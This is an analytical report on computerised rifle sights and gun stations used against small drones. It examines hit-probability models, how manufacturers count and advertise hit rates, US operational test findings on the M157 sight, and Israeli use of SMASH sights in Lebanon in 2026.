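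Suppose a soldier's aim wanders around the right point with an error of 3 milliradians on each axis. If the sight allows a shot only when the aim is within 2 milliradians of that point, the shots have an error of about 1 milliradian on each axis. The aim is that close about 20% of the time. Reducing the allowed distance to 1 milliradian halves the error of the shots, but the aim is then close enough only about 5% of the time.

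The wait grows with distance. At 200 metres the drone looks half as wide as at 100, so the zone must have half the radius to give the same chance of a hit, and the aim is inside it about a quarter as often. A soldier who steers the crosshairs well will wait less than this example implies, while one who is out of breath or frightened may wait longer.

While the computer delays the shot, a soldier with an ordinary rifle could be firing. The hit model uses the square of the error, so cutting the error to a third is worth as much as firing nine times as many shots, provided each shot's error is independent of the last. This strongly favors the computer, but only if the delay ends in a shot.

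Against a drone that hovers 100 metres away for five seconds, a soldier whose aiming error is 3 milliradians and who fires once a second has about a 46% chance of at least one hit. A single shot timed by the sight, with an error of 1 milliradian, has a 68% chance. If the sight allows at most one shot in the five seconds, it has to allow that shot in about seven out of ten engagements to match the ordinary rifle. A sight that usually allows two shots is clearly better than the ordinary rifle.

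The 46% is probably too high for a moving drone. A soldier who misjudges the lead on the first shot is likely to misjudge it the same way on the second, so the five shots are not independent. Seeing where the bullets go would help, but an ordinary bullet that misses against the sky leaves no mark. The computer therefore has an advantage, as long as its range estimate is good.

### From lock to kill

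Hit probability counts only the shots that leave the barrel. The soldier cares more about engagement success, the chance that the drone is stopped. For a single shot, this is the product of four chances:

engagement success = lock × release in time × hit × kill

Each factor is the chance that a step succeeds if the earlier steps did. If the soldier notices and locks onto the drone in 80% of engagements, the sight then releases a shot in time in 70% of those, the shot hits 68% of the time, and a hit brings the drone down 80% of the time, the overall chance of bringing it down is 0.80 × 0.70 × 0.68 × 0.80, or about 30%. The 68% comes from the model, and the other three inputs are invented.

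If 100 drones approach, 56 are shot at, 38 are hit and 30 are stopped. The hit rate is 68% if testers divide hits by shots, but 38% if they divide hits by all approaching drones. Both figures are correct, but only the second includes the drones that nobody managed to shoot at.

Weapons testers knew long before computerised rifle sights that a hit rate depends on what the hits are divided by. Weaver discusses a 1968 Army sniper study that divided hits by rounds fired. He notes that dividing by targets exposed would have given different values, because a target that the shooter never saw, or had no time to fire at, would have counted as a miss. The choice of divisor matters more for a shot-timing sight, which withholds shots on purpose. Tightening its tolerance would raise the hit rate per shot but could let more drones through.

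Even if every released shot hit, engagement success in the example would rise only from 30% to 45%, because 44 of the 100 drones would still arrive without being shot at. Faster locking and a shorter wait could help as much as better accuracy.

The last factor is below 100% because a hit may not stop the drone. A rifle bullet can pass through a plastic cover or clip a landing leg and leave the drone flying. A bullet that breaks a propeller or the battery will usually bring a quadcopter down, though a drone already diving at its target may still reach it.

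The four factors also have to be measured under the same conditions. A drone that weaves in front of trees is harder to lock onto, align with and hit. Multiplying a lock rate measured against clear sky by a hit rate measured against a hovering drone would overstate the chance of hitting it.

### One timed bullet, a burst or a shotgun

Before armies could put a computer on a rifle, they tried to make up for bad aim by firing more projectiles. The US Army's largest attempt was the Advanced Combat Rifle programme of the 1980s. According to the Los Angeles Times (1986), the Army wanted a rifle to help soldiers overcome "stress-induced aiming errors". It aimed to at least double the hit probability of the M16A2, then its standard rifle.

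Shisler and Mango report that the designers assumed aiming errors of 8 to 10 milliradians within 100 metres. Calculations suggested that, with errors that large, firing three projectiles in a suitable pattern would roughly double the chance that at least one hit. The Los Angeles Times' *Army Takes Aim at Replacing M-16 Rifle* describes the prototypes that four companies built. Colt's fired a cartridge with two bullets, one meant to diverge slightly from the other. Two others fired steel darts, and the Heckler & Koch rifle fired ammunition without a metal case.

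The Army tested all four at Fort Benning, Georgia, in 1990. It tried to stress the shooters with physical exercise, simulated return fire and targets that appeared briefly or moved. None of the prototypes hit more targets on the first trigger pull than the M16A2 did with single shots. The M16A2's three-round bursts did worse than its single shots beyond 75 metres, and at shorter distances there was no statistically significant difference between any of the weapons.

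Part of the explanation is mechanical. The darts scattered more than twice as widely as the bullets. Weaver also describes how recoil during a burst turns a standing shooter's upper body, which carries the later rounds up and usually to the right. Spreading the shots helps only when the aim is bad, and these shooters may have aimed better than the designers had assumed, since they scored well above ordinary recruits.

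The trial is only indirect evidence about drones, since its targets were man-sized silhouettes that moved at no more than 3.7 metres per second. But it gives good reason to doubt that firing a burst from an ordinary rifle will raise the chance of a hit as much as calculated. Ordinary optical sights also gave no advantage over iron sights at 75 to 300 metres, so a clearer view apparently did little to help hurried shooters.

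In the model, with an aiming error of 3 milliradians, each bullet has at most a 12% chance of hitting the small drone at 100 metres, so a three-round burst can't exceed about 35%. If the bullets fly close together, they hit or miss as a group and the chance stays near 12%. A single timed bullet has a 68% chance, if the sight releases it. But a burst can be fired without a lock or a wait for the right moment, so it may be the better choice when a drone appears suddenly at close range.

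A shotgun applies the same idea better because all its pellets leave together, before recoil can spoil the pattern. A hunting shotgun with a tight choke (a narrowed muzzle) puts about 70% of its pellets inside a circle 76 centimetres wide at 37 metres. With 100 pellets in the cartridge, a perfectly aimed shot would put about 14 within the outline of the small drone at 40 metres. If the aim were off by 40 centimetres, about five would still fall within it, while a rifle bullet would miss by 25 centimetres.

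This advantage fades quickly with distance. By 100 metres the pattern is so wide that even a perfect shot would put only two or three pellets on the drone, and they would be moving slowly. The shooter also has to aim further ahead of the drone with pellets. If they average 330 metres per second over 40 metres, a drone crossing at 20 metres per second moves 2.4 metres before they arrive, compared with 1 metre for the rifle bullet.

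Adding pellets also means making each one lighter, because recoil limits the total weight a person can fire from the shoulder. Weaver, writing about people and armour, warns that a weapon firing many small projectiles may hit more often but disable fewer targets. This is probably less of a problem against a small drone, because a pellet too light to stop a soldier can still break a plastic propeller.

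On these figures, the shotgun suits the last 40 metres and the timed rifle shot suits longer distances. A drone flying at 20 metres per second crosses those 40 metres in two seconds, which leaves time for one or two shots. A soldier with only a shotgun cannot engage the drone any earlier. A soldier with a shot-timing sight could try at 100 metres, with someone nearby carrying a shotgun in case the rifle never fires.

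## What do the makers' accuracy claims rest on?

The makers' accuracy claims rest on very little that an outsider can check. The most quoted figures for SMASH lead back to a bar chart that gives no shot counts and to the title of an online video. The best-documented result comes from a Dutch trial in 2021, but the published accounts give only the maximum number of shots per drone.

### The 80% chart

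Smart Shooter's 2026 datasheet for the SMASH 3000 has a chart labelled "Sample test results". It shows how often shooters who were standing, with nothing to rest the rifle on, hit a moving target 100 metres away with their first round. With an ordinary red-dot sight, experienced shooters hit it 20% of the time and trainees never did. With SMASH, both groups hit it 80% of the time.

The datasheet omits the number of participants, the number of shots, the target's size and speed, and who ran the test. It also doesn't identify the target as a drone. SMASH can track people too, and a person at 100 metres is a much bigger target than a small drone. The word "sample" leaves open whether other tests went worse.

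All the values in the chart are multiples of 20%, as they would be if each group had fired five shots with each sight. This may be a coincidence or the result of rounding, but nothing in the datasheet rules out a test that small.

The result is also old, since the same chart appears in Smart Shooter's *SMASH 2000 PLUS* (2022), the datasheet for an earlier model. DroneDJ's *Dutch Army takes down drones with the Smart Shooter system* (2020) reported gains of about 60% for experienced shooters and 80% for trainees. If these are percentage points, they match the chart, and Smart Shooter has advertised the same numbers since at least 2020 while changing both the sight and its software.

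The claim that SMASH quadruples the chance of a hit may come from the same test. In an Israeli military article, IDF (2023), an officer in Israel's weapons-development administration makes this claim about the first shot at a moving target. Experienced shooters in the chart went from 20% to 80% on that kind of shot. The Israeli military may have measured the gain separately, but the article describes no trial. It also doesn't give the starting hit rate, so the rise could have been from 5% to 20%, for example.

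SPARTANAT's *Smartshooter SMASH* (2025), an article about drone defence for police, gives similar figures. It reports that the hit rate rose from under 20% to above 80% in exercises and "certified tests", given trained teams and suitable weapons and ammunition. It doesn't state who certified the tests.

### The 95% hit rate

SmartShooter claims that SMASH can increase hit probability "by up to 95%" against small drones at 200 metres, according to Egozi's *SmartShooter Further Expands AI-Powered Fire-Control Systems for Frontline Counter-Drone Operations*. Read literally, that would raise a soldier's 20% chance of a hit, for example, to at most 39%. Gramegna instead gives a hit rate of 95%, and says it accounts for shooters who are exhausted or under fire.

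Neither article points to a test report. Gramegna's link leads to a line on Smart Shooter's press page that begins "95% Hit Rate!". GunsAmerica's *AI Your Rifle?* (2026) embeds a YouTube video about the SMASH 3000 whose title begins with the same words. The number of shots, the shooters, the size of the drones and the tester are undisclosed.

The figure is hard to believe for a small drone at 200 metres. In the hit model used earlier, a 95% hit rate at that distance against a drone 30 centimetres across requires a total error of at most about 0.31 milliradians. An M16A2 fired from a rest already has an error of 0.26 milliradians. This leaves only about 3 centimetres of error for the soldier's remaining tremor and any mistakes about range or lead. A 95% hit rate is more plausible if the drone was a metre across, or if the soldier had several shots.

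### What 19 hits in 20 shots would show

Suppose a maker tested the sight and 19 of 20 shots hit. The hit rate is 95%, but the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true hit rates that fit the result, runs from about 75% to nearly 100%. A sight with a true hit rate of 75% would still score 19 or more hits in about one of every 40 such tests. If the maker ran ten tests of a sight like this and advertised only the best result, it would have about a one-in-five chance of having a score of at least 19 to advertise.

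More shots narrow the interval. It runs from about 91% to 98% for 190 hits in 200 shots, but from 28% to over 99% for four hits in five, the smallest sample that could produce the 80% in Smart Shooter's chart.

Even these intervals are valid only if each shot is an independent test. If one good marksman fires all 200 shots at the same hovering drone, the result shows precisely how well that marksman hits that drone, but gives little idea of how a tired platoon would do against weaving drones.

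### Four ways to count the same hits

A hit rate also depends on what the tester divides by. Suppose 40 drones attack and soldiers lock onto 30 of them. The tracker loses four before the soldiers squeeze the trigger, which leaves 26. The sight releases one shot at each of 20 drones, but the right moment to fire at the other six never comes. Nineteen shots hit, which is 95% of the shots fired but 47.5% of the drones that attacked.

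| Hits divided by | Number | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Shots released | 20 | 95% |
| Trigger pulls | 26 | 73% |
| Locks | 30 | 63% |
| Drone attacks | 40 | 48% |

The maker could truthfully advertise 95% even though the soldiers hit fewer than half of the attacking drones.

Smart Shooter's chart gives a "first round hit rate", which probably means hits per shot released. If so, the comparison with the red-dot sight may be unfair even if the same people shot at the same targets. When a target moves so erratically that the rifle never lines up, SMASH blocks the shot and the attempt isn't counted, whereas a soldier with an ordinary sight fires anyway and the miss is counted.

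Some makers do report results per attack. Calibre Defence quotes a tester of the AD-LER shotgun cartridge who says it brought down nine of ten FPV drones flying different attack patterns at 30 to 60 metres, typically with no more than three shots per drone. Ten drones is a small sample, and the confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 55% to nearly 100%, but the test measures whether the drone is brought down, which is what matters to a soldier under attack.

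### Sixty-seven drones in the Austrian mountains

The Dutch Army tested SMASH in October 2020 and again early the next year. Most of the soldiers in the first trial had been introduced to the sight only that morning, according to Shephard's *Dutch Army tests SMASH counter-UAS solution*. They fired at several kinds of drone from up to 150 metres, and the company says they shot down every one. The company also says each drone took one shot, according to DroneDJ. Neither account gives the number of drones.

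sUAS News' *Dutch Army Tests Smart Shooter’s SMASH solution in the Austrian high mountains* (2021) has more detail on the second trial. Over two days of fog and blowing snow, soldiers fired at 67 drones, some hovering and some moving, from up to 200 metres. They hit all 67 with up to three shots each. Mönch's *High-Altitude Trials Score 100% Success* puts the hit rate per drone in its headline and the three shots in the text.

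The hit rate per shot was between 33%, if every drone took three shots to hit, and 100%, if each took one. It was probably well above 33%, because soldiers who hit with a third of their shots would hit only about 70% of drones within three tries and would almost never hit 67 in a row. For such a run to be at all likely, each shot must have at least about a 60% chance of hitting, assuming that the shots are independent and the drones equally hard to hit.

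That would be an impressive result against small, fast drones, but the account doesn't give the drones' size or speed. It also doesn't make clear how long the soldiers had, or whether the 67 include drones that flew past before anyone could fire. Shephard's *Dutch troops conduct more SMASH C-UAS trials* presents the result as the manufacturer's claim, although the Dutch Army ran the trial.

### Where 250 and 400 metres come from

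Smart Shooter (2025) advertises that the SMASH family can hit very small, fast drones at up to 250 metres. Smart Shooter's *SMASH X4* (2026) gives the same range for a sight with fourfold magnification and a laser rangefinder. The company now lists 100 metres for the unmagnified SMASH 3000, so a buyer who applied the claim for the whole family to that sight would expect two and a half times its listed range.

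Egozi reports that SMASH has intercepted drones at up to 400 metres in field trials, but does not name the weapon. The figure appears to come from a Smartshooter announcement about the Project VANAHEIM evaluation, which EDR Magazine carried in September 2025 under the title *Smartshooter Unveils SMASH 3000 for Heavy Machine Guns*. For that trial, the company put its sight on a heavy machine gun for the first time and mounted a Hopper gun station on a reconnaissance vehicle. NextGen Defense (2025) also attributes the 400-metre figure to this equipment, but does not give the drone size, number of rounds or number of misses.

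A single lucky hit is enough to support a claimed maximum range, so the claim doesn't imply any particular hit rate. In the hit model, the same aiming error gives a 68% chance of hitting a small drone at 100 metres, about 16% at 250 metres and about 7% at 400 metres.

### Does the rifle fire only when a hit is certain?

Smart Shooter has used the slogan "One Shot, One Hit" since at least 2020, and it claims in its datasheet that SMASH "ensures a first-round hit". Mor told Globes that the sight allows the shot when it calculates an "effectively guaranteed hit". Donlon (2025) repeats a similar claim from the developers in *Smart rifle scopes let US soldiers automatically shoot down enemy drones*.

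The company's own chart contradicts the claim that the rifle fires only when a hit is certain, because 20% of the first rounds in the chart missed. The advertised 95% hit rate would also mean that one shot in twenty missed.

The computer checks only that the rifle points at the aim point it has calculated, and the calculation can be wrong. A British soldier who demonstrated the sight to Janes described it better, saying that it releases the trigger only if an optimum shot is possible. In Army Times' *This new rifle optic basically guarantees one shot, one kill* (2018), a company representative said that "almost every bullet" would be on target, which allows for some misses.

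The datasheet also claims that fatigue and stress no longer affect accuracy. The equal scores for trainees and experienced shooters fit this claim, but a test with only a few shots could easily miss a large difference between the two groups. A frightened soldier may also need longer to line up the rifle, and the chart doesn't show aiming time.

Smart Shooter recommends SMASH on its website for shooting at someone behind a human shield, because the computer will choose the "optimum moment" to fire. Even the best available moment may offer a poor chance of a hit, which could matter a great deal in a hostage rescue. The company gives no hit rate on the website for this kind of shot.

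### Claims for gun stations and other weapons

The most specific claim for a gun station comes from Allen Control Systems, the Texas maker of Bullfrog, a motorised mount for machine guns. The company reported that Bullfrog scored kills on all seven drones "within range" during a US Army exercise in early 2025. An Army captain ruled on each kill, which is better evidence than a company's own count. But the announcement omits how many drones stayed out of range, how many rounds the gun fired, and whether the ammunition was live. Seven drones is also a small sample, and the 95% confidence interval for the kill rate extends down to 59%.

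Other claims for Bullfrog are forecasts. In 2024 Allen Control Systems expected it to be more accurate than anything else ever developed, at about $10 per kill. An announcement the next year put the cost at a single bullet. According to Janes, the company's website gives a maximum effective range of 800 metres and a firing rate of 850 rounds per minute. A rifle-calibre bullet takes more than a second to fly that far, and in one second a drone turning at 1 g moves almost 5 metres off its predicted path. Mathews (2025) reports in *Gun turret startup Allen Control Systems raises $30 million Series A round* that the company tests on a shooting range where it has bought space, and also brings policymakers and investors there to watch.

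ZeroMark makes equipment that corrects the aim of a handheld weapon. In Israel Hayom's *A personal Iron Dome* (2024), its chief executive promised "a high likelihood of a hit" but gave no figure. The company later invited a reporter to watch people shoot at cheap drones in rural Virginia. Axios' *ZeroMark shows off counter-drone gun gear* (2024) reported that some shots missed and that novices needed time to learn. This evidence is informal, but it comes from a reporter rather than the seller.

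TrackingPoint's accuracy claims are inconsistent. In company text on The Firearm Blog, it promised five times the first-shot success of traditional firearms at up to 1,200 yards (about 1,100 metres). GunsAmerica cited US Army research that put the chance of a first-shot hit at 1,000 yards below 5%, and reported that TrackingPoint had raised it to at least 70%. That is at least a 14-fold increase, whereas a fivefold increase would give less than 25%. After a charity shooting event, the company told Design World that it believed soldiers of any skill level would score 100%.

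### Secret trials and repeat orders

Smart Shooter may have better data than it publishes. *Fire Control-Enabled Rifle Sight Tested by US Army* (Ball, 2020) describes tests that compared an earlier SMASH with the Army's standard sights over thousands of rounds, at 25 to 400 metres. An army has good reason to keep such results secret, because details of when the sight fails would help an enemy avoid it. Officials can be guarded even about public events. *Joint Counter-Small UAS Office conducts successful counter drone-swarm demonstration* (U.S. Army) reports that an official declined to discuss how well each company's equipment had worked while his office was still evaluating the results.

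Secrecy doesn't explain all the gaps, though. Smart Shooter already advertises an 80% hit rate. Disclosing how many shots that figure is based on would give an enemy almost no advantage and would let buyers judge whether to believe it.

The makers can also point to their customers. Mor told Globes that Smart Shooter sells to 25 countries, and several armies have ordered more sights after using the first ones. This is some evidence that soldiers find them useful. But an army with few other ways to shoot down drones might sensibly buy a sight that raises its hit rate from 10% to 30%, even though 30% would be far below the rate the company advertises. Orders also rise when the threat grows, and Mor acknowledges that the wars have increased demand.

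### What a usable test report would disclose

The table lists the details a reader needs to interpret a hit rate and what the accounts of the three most specific results provide on each.

| Information | 80% chart | Dutch trial, 2021 | Bullfrog, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of targets | Not given | 67 | 7 in range, total not given |
| Shots fired | Not given | Up to 3 per drone | Not given |
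| Shooters | Trainee and experienced, numbers not given | One platoon, experience not given | Not given |
| Target size | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Speed and path | "Moving" | Hovering or moving | Not given |
| Range | 100 m | Up to 200 m | "Within range" |
| Light and weather | Not given | Fog and blowing snow | Not given |
| Drone's position known beforehand? | Not given | Not given | Not given |
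| Time allowed | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Who ran the trial | Not given | Dutch Army | US Army exercise |

A usable report would fill in every row, name the software version and count every attack, including those in which nobody fired. To measure the gain from the computer, the same soldiers should also face the same targets with an ordinary sight. Half should use the ordinary sight first, so that practice doesn't favour whichever sight comes second.

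Hit rates depend on target size. A photograph in Lange shows students at Fort Sill firing SMASH at a balloon attached to a drone. This is a sensible way to train without destroying a drone each time, but a shot that hits the balloon might have missed the drone. In the hit model, with an error of 1 milliradian at 200 metres, doubling the target's width raises the chance of a hit from 25% to 68%.

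## What have independent tests and combat use shown?

The Pentagon's test office found that soldiers rated the M157 poorly and that most of the automatic rifles carrying it lost their zero. Those tests covered fighting people on the ground, so they don't show how useful the sight is against drones. SMASH has fewer public test results but has been used in combat for longer. In Lebanon in 2026, FPV drones kept killing and wounding Israeli soldiers after the military sent in hundreds more SMASH sights. But soldiers often noticed a drone only seconds before it struck, and some units had no such sight.

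### Demonstrations, user evaluations and operational tests

A demonstration shows that equipment can work, but the organiser or the maker usually chooses the targets and conditions, and often the operators. In a user evaluation, soldiers try the equipment and report what they like and what needs fixing. This can reveal a badly placed button, but it may not produce a hit rate. An operational test is more demanding because ordinary soldiers have to do their job with the equipment in conditions close to combat, and someone other than the maker judges how they did.

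In practice, the labels for these tests overlap. For fiscal 2023, DOT&E described a planned "limited user test" of the Army's new rifles and sight as equivalent to an operational demonstration under Pentagon rules. It warned that the test would not be enough to fully judge whether the weapons were effective, which would have to wait for a larger operational assessment a year later.

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983 to give an independent view of whether weapons work. The decision followed reports of M16s malfunctioning in Vietnam and embarrassing test failures of an anti-aircraft gun, according to *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO).

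### Three years of findings on the M157

When DOT&E wrote its fiscal 2023 report, it had too little data to judge the sight. The Army had checked whether the sight met the contract's requirements and asked soldiers for feedback, but had not yet tested it in realistic conditions. The new rifles' cartridge was also too powerful for the ranges where the Army normally tests weapons for urban and close-quarters combat.

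Soldiers then used the weapons in an operational demonstration in October 2023. DOT&E reported that the soldiers rated the sight's usability "below average/failing". It also found that the rifle with the sight mounted had a low probability of completing one 72-hour wartime mission without a critical failure.

The 72-hour finding covers the rifle and the sight together, and DOT&E published no separate figures. *Soldiers Give the Army's New Rifle Optic Low Ratings*, a press article from early 2025, quotes the finding straight after the usability rating, so readers could easily mistake it for a finding about the sight alone. If, for example, the rifle completed 95% of such missions and the sight completed 40%, and their failures were independent, the pair would complete 38%. Swapping the two figures would give the same result.

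DOT&E told the Army to keep improving the reliability of the sight and of both weapons, which is some evidence that the sight and the weapons were both at fault. It did not publish its definition of a critical failure. If the M157's electronics fail and its display goes dead, that might count as a critical failure of the sight, even though a soldier can still aim with the etched mark and fire the rifle.

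The Army began issuing the sight in March 2024 under an urgent release, two months before DOT&E completed its classified report on the demonstration. *Soldiers Give the Army's New Rifle Optic Low Ratings* cites budget documents that show spending of about $585 million on 50,161 sights through fiscal 2025, or roughly $11,700 each. The Army planned to buy 124,749 in all.

The operational assessment followed in October 2024 at Fort Campbell, Kentucky. Its most favourable result, in DOT&E's fiscal 2025 report, was that soldiers consistently qualified with their new weapons and showed they could engage targets at extended distances. The public report doesn't give the distances or the share of shots that hit. The rifles and ammunition were also new, so the sight may account for only part of this result.

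The worst result was that most M250 automatic rifles with the M157 did not keep their zero during the assessment or an earlier airborne test. If the zero shifts by 1 milliradian, the bullet lands 50 centimetres from the aim point at 500 metres, which is enough to miss a person.

DOT&E doesn't identify the cause. The adjustment inside the sight may have moved, or the mount may have shifted under the recoil of automatic fire. DOT&E reports no such problem for the M7 rifle, which uses the same sight, so the problem may come from pairing the sight with the automatic rifle rather than from the sight alone.

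Complaints about the sight's ergonomics also persisted. The Army had made several technical changes to the weapons and sight after the 2023 demonstration, and the 2024 assessment was supposed to verify them. DOT&E still concluded that reliability, safety and the fit between soldier and equipment needed improvement. It did not publish a new result for the 72-hour mission, so it is unclear how much the changes helped.

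| Fiscal year | Main event | Result for the sight |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Technical tests and soldier feedback | Too little data to judge |
| 2024 | Operational demonstration, October 2023 | Usability "below average/failing"; rifle and sight together unlikely to finish a 72-hour mission without a critical failure |
| 2025 | Operational assessment, October 2024 | Soldiers could engage distant targets; most M250s with the sight lost zero; ergonomic complaints persisted |

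The Army ran a smaller follow-up during a 2025 exercise at Fort Polk, Louisiana. According to *Revolutionizing operational testing* (Blakely, Lorenson and Mort, 2025), a small team surveyed hundreds of soldiers about the ammunition, fire control and weapons, focusing on which problems from the earlier test remained. The article doesn't report which did. It quotes a sergeant who found hitting distant targets effortless, "like having a cheat code", and a specialist who liked his weapon but had trouble with the bipod. It gives no hit rates, and neither soldier mentions the zero.

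Quotes like these are weak evidence because the Army chooses which ones to publish. For example, *Soldiers Give the Army's New Rifle Optic Low Ratings* reports that the Army released a video of a non-commissioned officer praising the M157 after a month of testing. He later said this was the "one nice thing" he had to say about it, after ten minutes of criticism.

None of these tests covered drones, which would probably be harder to hit with the M157 because they are smaller and usually faster than people. The M157's problems with reliability and zero would also matter against drones.

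### Why the office stopped overseeing the tests

In July 2025 DOT&E removed the rifles and the sight from its operational test oversight list. It said it did so because the Army had completed operational testing and the office had finished its reports to inform decisions on issuing the weapons and on full-rate production. It still oversees live-fire testing of the weapons and ammunition, which covers what the bullets do to their targets.

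POGO describes the decision as part of a larger cut to operational testing. On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to reduce its staff by more than half and ended its authority to hire the contractors who had filled gaps in its expertise. The office then cut the programmes under operational test oversight from 251 to 152. POGO argues that the cuts put troops at risk, because operational tests show whether a weapon will be useful in combat and not just whether it meets its specifications.

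Both explanations can be true. The Army had finished its planned assessment, and an office with half its staff has to drop something. But 99 programmes are unlikely to have all finished testing at about the same time, so the office's reason for dropping this one probably doesn't explain the whole cut.

Some of the work on the M157 also looks unfinished. In fiscal 2023, DOT&E expected more testing if the Army moved the weapons from their fast-track programme to a regular one, a move the Army planned for the third quarter of fiscal 2026. A year later, DOT&E listed hot-weather and tropical tests for fiscal 2025, but its next report doesn't mention them. Most importantly, someone needs to check whether the M250 now keeps its zero. The Army can do this itself, and its Operational Test Command is separate from the office that buys the weapons, but the Army would then be judging its own programme.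 Congress set up DOT&E to supplement that kind of internal testing.

### How far the SMASH trials go

The SMASH trials in the previous section fall into all these categories, and none has a public report as informative as DOT&E's short summaries. The American comparison with standard sights that Ball described sounds closest to a proper test, but his article gives no hit rates.

The Dutch trials were mostly user evaluations, with some features of an operational test, such as ordinary soldiers and bad weather. They are good evidence that soldiers can learn to use SMASH quickly and hit drones with it. But the drones were not attacking the soldiers, and soldiers at a firing trial know that a drone is coming.

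Australia has chosen the SMASH 3000 for a technology evaluation under the LAND 156 programme. Egozi's *AI-Powered SMASH 3000 Fire Control System Selected for Australian Army Counter-Drone Evaluation* explains that the Australians will assess the sight as part of an interim set of counter-drone equipment for soldiers on foot. The selection shows only that they consider the sight worth testing, and the article has no results yet.

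The M157's history is a reason to test SMASH for longer. A sight can do well during a morning on the range and then lose its zero after a parachute jump or several days of rough handling. Photographs published by Blakely and colleagues show soldiers at Fort Campbell using the M157 in a 72-hour mission against other soldiers playing the enemy. A comparable test of SMASH would send soldiers on patrol for three days without telling them when drones would appear, and would count the drones that nobody noticed as well as the ones that soldiers shot at.

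### Hundreds of sights for Lebanon

Egozi also calls SMASH "combat-proven". Soldiers have certainly used it in combat, but that doesn't show how often it worked. Lebanon in 2026 is the obvious place to look for evidence, because Israel was using the sight there against the kind of drone armies want it for.

Israeli troops had few defences when fibre-optic drones began attacking them that spring. *Commanders warn* (Israel National News) cites a commander in the area who said soldiers were mainly told to stay alert and open fire if they identified a drone. Some units hung nets over their positions and windows. In *Hezbollah deploys a potent new weapon designed to evade Israeli detection* (Mallo, Shalev and Liebermann, 2026), an Israeli military source said little could be done beyond physical barriers like these.

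In May, officials in the Israeli ground forces confirmed that they had recently sent hundreds of SMASH sights to Lebanon. According to Israel National News, the military had previously issued the sights mainly to infantry units but had since bought more and was distributing them more widely. Smart Shooter executive Shir Ahuvia told The Jerusalem Post that the military had bought the system to stop drones, but the article gives no count of the drones it had stopped.

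Hundreds of sights would equip only a small share of the force in the area, which included soldiers from at least two divisions. Even if it numbered only 10,000, 500 sights would be one for every 20 soldiers. In Ynetnews' *‘No answer to AliExpress explosive Hezbollah drones’*, a reservist sergeant in one of the divisions said that the army had few "Pagion" sights, which lock onto a moving target, and that his own force had none. He gave the interview at about the time the army confirmed the new deliveries. Pagion, also spelled Pigion, means "dagger" and is almost certainly the Israeli military's name for SMASH.

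A major serving elsewhere in Lebanon told the same outlet that his unit had everything it needed. Both accounts may be accurate, because armies rarely distribute new equipment evenly. Casualties in a unit without the sight are not evidence of how well the sight works.

### Three or four seconds

Soldiers can't lock onto a drone they haven't noticed. Fibre-optic drones emit no radio signal for a sensor to detect, and Hezbollah's are often no larger than a dinner plate. Shai Kurianski, whose company sells drone-detection software, says in Diamond's (2026) *Israel’s military and tech industry race to counter Hezbollah’s latest threat* that most soldiers get three or four seconds of warning, when they hear the drone. He has a commercial interest in stressing the problem, but soldiers also told Ynetnews that they repeatedly spotted drones only seconds before impact (*IDF curbed anti-tank threat,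 but Hezbollah drones expose new danger in Lebanon*).

At 20 metres per second, a drone covers 60 to 80 metres in three or four seconds, so it is already within the 100 metres that Smart Shooter now lists for the SMASH 3000 when the soldier first hears it. If the soldier has four seconds and takes two to raise the rifle, find the drone and lock onto it, the drone is 40 metres away when the sight starts waiting for alignment. At that distance a shotgun may be the better weapon.

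Kurianski wants to give soldiers 20 or 30 seconds instead. With 20 seconds of warning, a soldier could have the rifle up and pointing in the right direction while the drone was still several hundred metres away, and could then use all five seconds the drone takes to cross the last 100 metres. Better detection would probably save more lives here than a better sight, and would also make existing sights more useful.

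The Israeli military seems to have reached a similar conclusion. It told Ynetnews that the main difficulty with fibre-optic drones was detection, and it planned several layers of defence. Nets would protect troops and vehicles, radars would watch from different angles, and soldiers would use shotguns, special ammunition and fixed guns connected to the sensors. Later in May, it prepared to give combat teams new detection kits. Officials told Ynetnews that the kits might work less than 90% of the time but could give soldiers a few more seconds to take cover.

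Darkness makes the problem worse. Crissy (2026) reports in *Israel tested over 100 countermeasures, but Hezbollah FPV drones still threaten troops* that one August attack wounded an officer and two soldiers at about 2:30 a.m. At that hour many soldiers are asleep, and those on watch have to find a small dark object against a dark sky. A sight with good night vision helps only once a soldier is pointing it at the right part of the sky.

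Many of the more than 100 proposed devices never reached a soldier, although the headline of that article may suggest that they had all failed against Hezbollah's drones. In May, Ynetnews had reported that defence officials examined the proposals and rated them red, yellow or green. They rejected the red ones, sent the yellow ones for more testing and began moving the green ones to the field. SMASH was already in use at the time, and officials were considering other weapons to add to it, including shotgun-style weapons that fire nets.

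### What the casualty figures can't show

The public figures show that drones remained dangerous after the new sights arrived, but those figures measure different things and are hard to compare.

| Date | Figure | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | Over 80 drones launched, about 15 hits | "Recent weeks" | Alma Research Center, in Israel National News |
| May 2026 | More than 100 soldiers wounded, 3 people killed | The campaign so far | Ynetnews |
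| June 2026 | At least 12 soldiers killed | Since March | Diamond |
| August 2026 | More than 70 attacks | Hezbollah's own claims since March | Crissy |

The first row comes from an Israeli research centre's analysis in Israel National News' *Hezbollah’s FPV Explosive Drone threat*. Its figures imply that about 19% of the drones hit. Rifle fire may have shot down some of the other 65 or so, but nets, pilot error, broken cables and technical faults can also stop a drone. The analysis doesn't break these down by cause, so the sights' share is unknown. The last row gives fewer attacks over five months than the centre counted in a few weeks, possibly because Hezbollah counts several drones as one attack or doesn't claim its failures.

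Deaths rose from three in one May count to at least 12 by late June, after the army had sent the extra sights, and the pace of attacks later fell. Neither change shows whether the sights worked. Deaths may have risen because Hezbollah launched more drones or improved its tactics, and the two counts may use different definitions of a drone death. When attacks fell, nets, shotguns and detection kits were also reaching soldiers.

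Casualty totals can reveal little about how well a sight works. Suppose, as an invented example, that Hezbollah sends 80 drones against small groups of soldiers, a third of the groups have a SMASH sight, and soldiers notice half of the drones in time to use it. A sight that stops 60% of the drones soldiers have time to engage would stop eight of the 80, while one that stops 20% would stop about three. The first sight is three times as effective, but casualty totals vary too much during a war for a difference of five drones to be noticeable.

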